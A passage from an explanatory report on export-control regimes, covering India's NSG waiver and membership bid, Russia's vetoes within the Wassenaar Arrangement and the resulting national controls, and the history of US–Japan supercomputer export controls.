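India could not meet the 1992 rule without opening its weapons programme to inspectors. Russia still sold it nuclear fuel and equipment between the late 1990s and 2007. Russia claimed that an earlier agreement covered the sales, as China did for its sales to Pakistan. It also invoked an exception for supplies essential to a reactor's safety. Reitmann reports that other members objected that the agreement contained no specific commitment to supply anything and that Russia had shown too little evidence of a safety risk.

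After its 2005 nuclear bargain with India, the United States asked the NSG for an open exemption. The members discussed an American draft in August 2008 but did not agree on it. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) and expected a revised draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted six governments that openly opposed the deal, and it accused Washington of "strong-arm pressure" on them. Some European officials still resented that pressure years later.

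The members met again in Vienna from 4 to 6 September. On the second day, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated his country's pledges in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). He added that India would not use nuclear weapons first and wanted to become a supplier itself, particularly of thorium-based fuel. All 45 members approved the waiver the next day. In the Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG*, Rakesh Sood, who later became the Indian prime minister's special envoy for disarmament, says that China had opposed the waiver but did not want to be the only holdout.

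The text, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, records what India had undertaken to do:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones in stages, and put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection
- sign an Additional Protocol for wider inspection of the civilian facilities
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty against producing more material for bombs
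- refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it
- control its nuclear exports effectively and follow the NSG's lists and guidelines

None of this reduced India's arsenal, and India itself drew up the plan for separating its facilities. In return, NSG members could sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for peaceful use in the inspected facilities. Enrichment and reprocessing technology stayed under the stricter rules that apply to every buyer. Members had to tell each other at every annual meeting which Trigger List sales to India they had approved.

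The waiver does not directly mention any future Indian nuclear test, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. If a member thinks circumstances call for consultations, the members must meet, but nothing in the text ends the trade automatically. Each government can still refuse to sell.

WILPF called the waiver a violation of the NPT, but this is debatable because the treaty's article on exports requires inspection of nuclear supplies, and the waiver kept that inspection in place. However, the treaty's parties had agreed in 1995 that new supplies should go only to states with full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the NSG's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). India met neither condition, so the waiver conflicted more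 clearly with this 1995 political commitment than with the treaty.

### Trade without a vote

The waiver left decisions on nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India went on to sign nuclear cooperation agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Kazakhstan and Russia, among others, according to Kimball's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (2016).

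American companies benefited less at first, although their government had done most to obtain the waiver. Indian law mattered more to these companies than India's absence from the NSG. In August 2010 India passed a law on liability for nuclear accidents that made them reluctant to sell there. India repealed it only in December 2025, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reported that the government said in August 2026 it intended to open the nuclear sector to private and foreign investors.

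Under the waiver, the NSG's chair also consults India about changes to the guidelines, a privilege ordinary adherents don't have. The members can still adopt changes that India dislikes, including tighter rules on enrichment and reprocessing. India also doesn't take part in the meetings where members exchange information about suspicious buyers.

These gaps explain India's interest in membership better than a need for fuel. After the setback in 2016, India's foreign ministry argued that quick admission would have helped the country act on the Paris climate agreement. However, the waiver already let India buy reactors. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, put "strategic legitimacy" first among India's goals, ahead of access to advanced nuclear technology.

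### The bid at Seoul

The NSG's members discussed Indian membership at every annual meeting from 2011 and were still divided in June 2014, according to ORF, a New Delhi think tank. India formally applied in May 2016, on the 12th according to Sood or the 15th according to Kimball. Pakistan applied on 19 May.

The United States lobbied hard for India, and on 3 June Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to several doubtful governments asking them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, wrote to the NSG's chair that the group needed more discussion before it could review any particular state outside the NPT. Because he was objecting to formal discussion of the applications, a vote against India might never become necessary.

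The members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. India's foreign secretary lobbied delegations there, while Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked President Xi Jinping for support at a summit in Tashkent but received no public commitment. The members resumed talks after dinner on the first evening but did not resolve the question of the NPT.

Diplomats told The Hindu that China tried to block any discussion of India's application. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland questioned admitting a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil, itself a former target of nuclear controls, and Turkey wanted the group to agree on membership criteria first. Switzerland's position surprised some observers because The Wire had reported that the Swiss supported India after a visit by Modi.

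India's supporters are hard to count. Indian officials spoke of at least 32 governments in one account and 38 in another. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed 12 opponents of concessions to India, including Russia, which Kimball counts as a supporter. Public statements may also be an unreliable guide, since diplomats told Kimball that some governments that publicly backed India had joined China in asking for further consultations.

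The meeting ended with an agreement to continue discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty. India blamed "one country" for raising procedural hurdles. China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, replied that "dozens of countries" shared its view. Both were partly right. Several governments had objections of their own, but according to The Hindu, only China had tried to prevent the discussion.

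### Whether the treaty is a condition

Wang told reporters that the NSG had five criteria for membership and that the NPT was "a must". Sood answers that the group lists factors to consider, not criteria. The NSG's text supports him on this point and allows an "equivalent" agreement in place of the NPT. Brazil joined the NSG in 1996, two years before it ratified the NPT, and France helped found the group while refusing to sign the treaty.

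But neither precedent fits India well. Brazil had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities and had no nuclear weapons. France had nuclear weapons, but it was one of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers because they tested a device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. By 2016 every NSG member had signed the NPT (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016). The NSG's text leaves room to admit India, but the members would have to accept some agreement as "equivalent" to a treaty that India rejects.

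The group's guidelines apply different rules to nuclear-weapon states and other states. One delegate told Kimball that if the group admitted India, it would have to reconsider what "nuclear-weapon state" meant. In 2008 the members had agreed that their waiver did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

### Pakistan and the search for common criteria

Sood considers Pakistan's application part of a coordinated strategy with China to block India. He is not neutral, but the timing and China's insistence on treating all states outside the treaty together support his view. Pakistan also had its own reason to apply, because if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's admission. India promised not to, but no NSG rule would have bound it to that promise.

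Pakistan's application made little progress. Diplomats told The Hindu that the members did not discuss it in Seoul. Pakistan faces the same objections as India, as well as concerns about its record of spreading nuclear technology, particularly through Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales.

In November 2016 the members met in Vienna to consider papers from several governments and a former NSG chair, probably Rafael Grossi of Argentina, whom they had asked to facilitate the talks. *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process to Address the Issue* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes China's proposal. The group would first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT and only then consider individual applications. The formula would have to be non-discriminatory and leave the treaty's authority intact.

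These two conditions are hard to meet together. A formula strict enough to protect the NPT would probably exclude both applicants, while one that only India could meet would draw accusations of discrimination. Common criteria would still have an advantage over another exemption, because Pakistan would know how to qualify. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, China was less flexible by January 2019 and said that India would have to sign the NPT first. Signing would require India to give up its nuclear weapons.

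### China's vote

The comparison with 2008 suggests that a country that joined earlier can block the next candidate if it is willing to accept the diplomatic consequences. China could also have vetoed the waiver, but did not do so once other opponents gave way. Sood attributes the change to China's greater strength and more assertive leaders. He also cites Chinese statements that India's entry would upset the balance in South Asia, a concern that has little to do with India's export controls.

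Three days after the Seoul meeting, India joined the MTCR, where China has no vote. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey also belong to the MTCR and accepted India there, so they did not oppose India as such. This does not prove that China alone kept India out of the NSG, since the NPT matters far more to nuclear trade than to missiles. But without China, the remaining doubters would have faced American pressure much as they did in 2008, when they yielded.

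### Reward or restraint

Opponents of admission argue on principle that India should not profit from staying outside the NPT. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the treaty as a balance between disarmament, preventing the spread of weapons and sharing peaceful technology. Most of its parties gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. India did neither and still obtained the technology. NSG membership would also give India a veto over the rules those parties must follow when they buy nuclear technology.

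Supporters of Indian membership answer that the NSG needs to include capable suppliers. An analyst at the US-based Council on Foreign Relations thinks the legal changes India made to join the supplier groups have helped non-proliferation overall. Canada's acting high commissioner in New Delhi said in 2016 that Indian specialists could help the group strengthen its controls.

The waiver has weakened the arguments for and against admitting India. India already has most of the commercial reward that opponents wanted to withhold, and it has already promised the restraint that supporters hope to secure. Its exclusion now harms members mainly by limiting the exchange of information. An Indian licensing officer who does not know that another government has refused a buyer may approve the same order. But according to Reitmann, members now share less with governments they regard as rivals, so admitting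 India might improve the exchange less than it once would have. He also reports criticism that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities, which would make it harder to present India as a model for later applicants.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

American support for India's membership has not ended the deadlock. President Joe Biden reaffirmed that support in September 2021, and Russia had said in 2017 that it would raise the matter with China. In May 2025, Reitmann found that the members still could not agree on admitting either India or Pakistan.

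The NSG had no more members in May 2026 than at the Seoul meeting. In its updated description of itself, the group keeps the 2016 wording on treaties and says it is open to more supplier countries. In May 2026, Argentine ambassador Francisco Tropepi reported to a conference of the NPT's parties on the group's work since 2022. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* (2026) covered control lists, industry workshops and outreach to African states, but did not mention India's application or any new members.

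India is still seeking support one government at a time. In a joint statement issued during Modi's visit to Slovakia in June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* presented this as support, but the phrase does not commit Slovakia to backing India's admission.

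## Russia: from target of CoCom to founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement

For four decades the Soviet Union was the main target of CoCom, the Western embargo committee. In 1995 Russia became a founding member of CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the group's consensus rule to veto controls that Western members wanted on new advanced technologies, much as China has used the same rule in the NSG to keep out a candidate. Many of those Western members have adopted the controls anyway, in national or EU law.

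### CoCom's embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in Paris in 1950 without a founding treaty. By the time it closed, it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Its members kept three common lists, covering arms, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses, including computers. They restricted sales of everything on these lists to the Soviet Union, its allies and China.

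Before the French government could license a firm to sell a sensitive machine to Moscow, it had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any other member could refuse. The United States could therefore block such sales by its allies' firms.

The embargo lost its main purpose when the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994.

### The founding bargain

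Russia had inherited most of the Soviet arms industry, which badly needed foreign customers. Outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, it could have sold to any buyer that the members refused. Western governments also hoped to draw a reforming Russia into the world economy, and continuing CoCom's embargo would have worked against that. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the American and Russian governments had decided to work together to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the high-technology market. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, kept their existing restrictions during the talks, and reached agreement in December 1995. CoCom's nuclear list went to the NSG.

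The United States would not accept Russia as a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement while Russia was free to keep selling arms to Iran. In June 1995, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin reached a confidential agreement. Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish deliveries under existing ones by the end of 1999, and the United States promised to support Russia's admission. The exemption for existing contracts resembled the one China later claimed for its reactors in Pakistan. Russia missed the deadline, and in November 2000, after the agreement had become public, it told Washington that it would no longer observe the terms. Russia had by then been a member for more than four years, and the group had no way to penalize it.

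The founding members also included six former Soviet allies (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia) and Ukraine, a former Soviet republic. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 as well.

To get this wider membership, Western governments gave up the power to stop each other's sales, and each Wassenaar member now decides alone on its exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, some members of the US Congress were dissatisfied and doubted that the group could coordinate controls aimed at particular countries.

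In CoCom, a single member could veto another member's sale, so goods were not exported when members disagreed. A single Wassenaar member can instead block a new control, which usually leaves each government free to sell the goods as it likes.

### Consensus before the invasion

For its first 26 years the Wassenaar Arrangement worked, though slowly. Members updated the lists and admitted new members with Russia's consent. These included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Russia has kept out of the MTCR. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) reported that eight EU countries were outside the MTCR but only Cyprus was outside Wassenaar.

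Even under favourable circumstances, a new item could take up to three years to reach the Wassenaar control list, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Russia was only part of the reason for the delay, since members usually had just one chance a year to add items.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia's membership brought some transparency about its exports. Other members had also expected Russia to become more careful about selling to unstable regions, but it did not. The Center adds that Russia sometimes obstructed changes to the control lists and tended to treat information exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence.

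### Member and target at once

In 2022 most of CoCom's former members again cut off technology to Russia, this time through national and EU sanctions. That May the European Commission also removed Russia from the destinations to which EU firms could send certain dual-use goods under a general licence, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Russia was once more a target, but it kept its seat and vote in Wassenaar. Because it is a member, the others do not have to tell the group when they refuse exports to Russia.

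CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* says the group has no procedure for expelling Russia, and that any decision to do so would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. An attempt might also alienate other governments, and the group could lose several members instead of one. CSIS thinks Russia stays because membership gives it status, ensures that the group is not turned against it and lets it veto proposals that would harm its interests.

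The members have kept meeting. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the Irish chair said only that work on the lists had "progressed". The Arrangement reported updated lists in 2023, and its Italian chair did so again in the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). Its 2025 statement named both Russia and Ukraine as participants. Russia has therefore not blocked every change, but these statements do not mention the proposals that failed.

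### What Russia blocked, and who says so

No government has published a list of the vetoed proposals, because the group's discussions are confidential. The evidence comes from Western officials and researchers, and it has become firmer over time. In its January 2024 White Paper, the European Commission said only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing Wolf (2023), *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, a former American export-control official's testimony to the US Senate. In May 2024, EU ministers committed to work on controls that the group's other members had agreed but "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as the EU's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, put it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

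In September 2025 the European Commission, no longer relying on reports, wrote in the memorandum accompanying its *Commission Delegated Regulation of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) that the groups had made few changes to their lists in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, stated in 2026 that Russia was vetoing new items in the MTCR and the NSG as well as Wassenaar, and that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

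The subjects of these proposals are easier to establish than their wording. SIPRI reports that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (3D printing) in Wassenaar before adopting them elsewhere. The items the EU later added on its own are probably the best public guide to what Russia blocked, but an imperfect one, because the EU published them together with ordinary changes that the groups had approved.

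Russia may also have used its veto against new members. The Geopost, drawing on RFE/RL reporting, named Russia as the country that had kept Montenegro out of Wassenaar. The evidence on Albania is weaker, because the Commission wrote that "one of the participating countries" had blocked Albania's accession without naming it.

### Matching controls outside the group

Governments began bypassing the deadlock in 2023 by writing similar controls into their own laws, and many more did so in 2024. Officials and analysts call this approach "Wassenaar minus one". The Commission's White Paper describes the first European measures, and CSIS lists those of 2024.

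| Date | Government | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies |
| May 2023 | Japan | Chipmaking equipment |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
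| June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| July 2024 | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
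| October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |
| November 2025 | European Union | Quantum computers and their cooling systems, chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, 3D printers |
| November 2026 | European Union | More chipmaking equipment, some advanced computing chips |

Not all of these controls began as proposals that Russia vetoed. The United States restricted chips and chipmaking equipment for China on its own in October 2022. According to the trade economist Robert Rogowsky, it reached an informal understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and the three governments never published the terms. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed from that understanding. Wassenaar could hardly have adopted the American measures even without Russia, since they applied to China by name.

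In September 2024 the United States linked the national measures by requiring licences worldwide for the newly listed items but exempting exports to countries with comparable controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024). The items include machines for printing metal parts and technology for transistors whose gate surrounds the current-carrying channel, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). CSIS counted eleven qualifying countries at first, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exemption covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them, and the Commerce Department publishes a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

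This arrangement rewards governments that match the American control list without giving any of them a veto over new items. Washington alone decides whether a partner's controls are good enough.

The EU had a harder problem, because goods move freely between its members. The White Paper gives the example of a Spanish firm that is barred from exporting a product to a country outside the EU but could sell it to a customer in another EU state without that control, who could then legally export it. EU law lets a government apply controls from another member's national list once the Commission has published them. But some governments lacked the legal power to do so, and others could only notify exporters one by one. The Commission issued a new compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

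A common EU list would close the gap, but the Commission could add items to it on its own authority only if EU states had committed to controlling them in the supplier groups. A Russian veto in Wassenaar therefore kept items off the EU list too. The White Paper proposed two solutions. The EU could pass a new law, which Parliament and the member governments would have to approve, or the governments could confirm that they had made the commitments internationally, even though the group had not adopted the items.

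They chose the second. On 23 May 2025 all 27 governments informed the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This wording is inaccurate for Cyprus, which has never belonged to the group, but it gave the Commission the legal basis it needed. The European Studies Unit (2025) at the University of Liège describes the resulting additions as items that EU states had endorsed but the groups could not agree on unanimously.

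The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The EU numbers its new chip entries in the 500s, such as 3A501, a range it does not use for items from the four groups' lists.

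The Commission repeated the procedure in 2026. The Brussels Times reported that the update announced in September again included commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The update came into force on 20 November. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters, lists new entries for machines that deposit thin layers of molybdenum and ruthenium, clean single wafers or make masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. In July the Commission had said it needed to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

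Thirty-two of Wassenaar's 42 members now have these controls: the 26 EU countries in the group, Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their lists overlap but are not identical, and they apply them differently. CSIS found that no American ally applied controls on advanced chips to China as a whole, with the partial exception of Taiwan, which is not in the group. Members such as India and Turkey have no duty to adopt these controls.

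### What Russia's membership achieved

Russia's conduct is considerable evidence that co-optation failed. Russia abandoned its promise on Iran, did not become noticeably more careful about its arms customers, and used its veto against the other members once it was at war with one of them. Its former allies Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia joined Wassenaar on the same terms, but all six have since entered the EU and so now apply the controls that Russia blocked. Because all seven countries joined Wassenaar, membership cannot explain why they diverged.

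The opposite view is that two decades of cooperation were worth having even if they ended badly. Other governments learned things about Russian exports that they would not have known otherwise, though Russia also learned about theirs. There is less evidence that membership restrained Russia. Outsiders cannot point to a sale that it turned down because of Wassenaar, and judging by the Iranian contracts, it seems to have given up little when the customer was important.

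The common lists are the more visible achievement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without belonging to the group, according to CSIS. Russian consent may have helped the lists spread, because it made them harder to dismiss as a Western embargo. SIPRI also sees value in the group since 2022, because officials used it to work out controls that they later adopted at home. This supports keeping Wassenaar, but the officials could have done the same work without Russia present.

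Russia's vetoes have delayed controls less than one might expect. The EU controlled quantum computers in November 2025, two and a half years after Spain did, while the normal procedure could take three years. The vetoes have done more harm to the group's reach, because a control adopted outside Wassenaar applies only in the countries that choose to adopt it, rather than to all 42 members. Russia is not the only cause of the group's weakness. SIPRI notes that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025, so the government that had done most to build the system was also withdrawing from it.

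Proposals to replace Wassenaar altogether have made little progress. Many countries base their laws on its lists, and CSIS found European governments worried that a new group would openly target China. Russia therefore still has the veto it received in the 1995 bargain, with no expiry date, although its promise about Iran ended after five years.

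## Supercomputer export controls and their targets, 1980s to 2000s

The closest precedent for controls on AI chips is a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, then the only major makers of supercomputers, to coordinate their sales of these machines. It was older and narrower than the Wassenaar Arrangement. India, Brazil, China and Russia all came under supercomputer controls, which the United States loosened in steps during the 1990s. By 2002 American firms could sell China, India and Russia computers almost 1,000 times as powerful as the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer, without a licence for each sale. Brazil had earned better treatment by changing its policies, but the United States loosened controls on the other three mainly because ordinary processors had caught up.

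### The arrangement between the United States and Japan

Japanese firms began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and the United States could no longer control the supply alone, so it negotiated a joint control arrangement with Japan, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US Commerce and Defense departments. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that the arrangement extended controls beyond the communist states that CoCom already covered.

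For the first seven years, the two governments worked from a list of about ten named machines. They added new models that exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million arithmetic operations a second on numbers with fractional parts. The terms were secret, and American manufacturers came to suspect that the Japanese government applied a looser standard to their Japanese rivals.

*Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), a Wisconsin Academy Review article opposing supercomputer exports, describes the arrangement as an agreement not to sell to developing countries that had rejected the NPT. India nonetheless obtained a machine in 1987, so the arrangement allowed exceptions in practice. The written terms also became more flexible when they were revised in June 1991. The White House (1991) announced that sales to countries outside the NPT would require strict safeguards, and that the two governments would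 consult each other before every such sale and might refuse some.

The 1991 revision also replaced the list of names with a speed threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure estimates a machine's raw speed from its design, not how fast it runs a particular program.

The safeguards depended on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan required none of each other and few of Britain or France. Buyers in South Korea and Sweden needed a security plan, buyers in some other countries also needed a government certificate, and buyers in Iran could expect to be refused. A plan might include 24-hour surveillance of the machine, software that recorded the programs it ran, and limits on who could use it.

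The arrangement had only two members, the United States and Japan, and applied the no-undercut principle more tightly than the larger supplier groups did. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. Washington wanted looser controls than Japan did. In 1993 it proposed raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, the State Department later suggested ending the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level.

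### India's Cray and the PARAM programme

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but by late 1986 its negotiations with the United States had been deadlocked for a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The United States had asked for American operators and surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. Washington reportedly dropped both demands. India also considered a Japanese machine, but in November 1986 the two suppliers agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, which limited India's ability to use one supplier's offer to get better terms from the other.

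India asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but accepted the single-processor XMP-14. India and the United States signed the agreements in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the United States did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable", but that the smaller model met India's needs and used the same processors (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987)).

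*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that the Cray supercomputer went to a weather centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994. It ran one program on one kind of data, so an audit could easily detect anything else. The restrictions seem to have worked. In 1992 the Times of India complained that scientists who wanted the Cray for calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles had been turned away.

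A second sale, of a $10 million Cray to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. The company built the machine around 1990, but American officials then argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. This account comes from a 1993 Washington Post report reproduced in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. The Bangalore machine would have been much harder to supervise than the weather computer because many researchers would have used it for many purposes. The Wisconsin Academy Review pointed out that calculating airflow around an aircraft wing is basically the same as calculating it around a missile's fin.

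By then India had its own computer, the PARAM. C-DAC, a government centre, had started work in 1988 and produced the first one within three years, using 300 person-years of labour and 370 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). The programme began after India had accepted the weaker Cray but well before the Bangalore sale collapsed. Its engineers could not make advanced processors, so they linked as many as 256 imported ones and divided each calculation among them. This technique, parallel processing, kept the price of a PARAM down to about $350,000, and by 1993 the machine had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

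The Washington Post report called the latest PARAM 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. That figure is plausible only as a comparison of peak speeds. Goodman and colleagues put the peak of a 64-processor PARAM from 1992 at 1.5 gigaflops, so 256 processors would reach about 6 gigaflops. The Cray's peak would then be about 214 megaflops, which is reasonable for a successor to the Cray-1, which peaked at 160 megaflops. But a parallel machine reaches its peak only if the programmer can keep all the processors busy at once, which is difficult for many problems.

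There is little independent evidence of PARAM's real performance. US Energy Department officials believed it rated about 2,000 MTOPS, but India would not let them test it. According to a popular story, PARAM came second at a supercomputer show in Zurich in 1990, but even if the story is true, PARAM was ranked only against the machines that ran there. When engineers adapted the weather centre's program for PARAM, one of them found that it "did not give exact results" and that its performance was unstable. That engineer had since moved to Cray's parent company. C-DAC's director answered that the program had been written for a Cray, and showed Martin and Raghuram a test with better results.

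Indian buyers treated PARAM as a partial substitute. In 1996 the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computers, was planning to buy a Cray because those machines would need modification for some high-speed work. Also in 1996, the American company Digital shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that had lost its Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

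Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought the refusal was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. A Cray official complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American firms. Both views had merit, because the controls set Indian scientists back several years and made their work much less convenient, but also gave India a reason to develop skills that the United States could not take back.

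### Four tiers and one measure

In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced a new system of supercomputer export controls that sorted countries into four tiers. It took effect in January 1996. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, lists the limits.

| Tier | Countries | Licence required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan and most of Western Europe | None |
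| 2 | 106, including Brazil and South Korea | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Russia, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The government assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: membership of supplier groups or adherence to their rules, an effective export-control system, weapons programmes, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and past licensing. Membership alone did not keep a country out of tier 3. Russia was placed there although it had just joined the MTCR and helped found Wassenaar.

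The new rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. The Commerce Department issued 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, and some computers reached military users. The United States had refused requests for supercomputers from Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. The Russian atomic energy minister admitted that one machine would help "confirm the reliability" of the arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. An IBM subsidiary still shipped 17 computers illegally to a weapons laboratory, and later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In China, American officials traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha, which had to return it in 1997.

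Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that made exporters notify the government of every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and gave officials ten days to object. The law also required officials to visit each machine after delivery, but China had refused such visits and agreed to them only in June 1998. An inspector could confirm that the computer was still in the building but, GAO found, could not tell what it was calculating.

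### How ordinary processors overtook the limits

By October 1999, an office server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors counted as a controlled supercomputer under the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one 550-megahertz Xeon, 2,383 for two, 4,584 for four and 8,983 for eight. But a Chinese firm could import the processors separately, because civilian buyers in China and Russia needed no licence for chips up to 1,900 MTOPS. The other parts for an eight-processor server were generally uncontrolled too.

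The government responded by raising the limits to match the next generation of servers. This table compares the limits for civilian buyers in tier 3 with ordinary hardware, using figures from GAO, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

| Limit announced | MTOPS | Ordinary hardware near or above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Eight Xeon processors, October 1999: 8,983 |
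| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight faster Xeons, expected July 2000: 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor server, expected early 2001: 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Itanium processors: 190,000 |

There were smaller rises in between, to 20,000 in early 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001.

The higher limits still applied to single machines, but buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. By February 2000 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had confirmed that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton set six months later. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at an Indian research centre and called the control system "ineffective".

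Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of problems and move the data by hand. MTOPS missed such differences because it depended mainly on processor speed and largely ignored memory and the connections between machines. In December 2005 Wassenaar's members agreed to replace MTOPS with a new formula.

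### Why the controls eased

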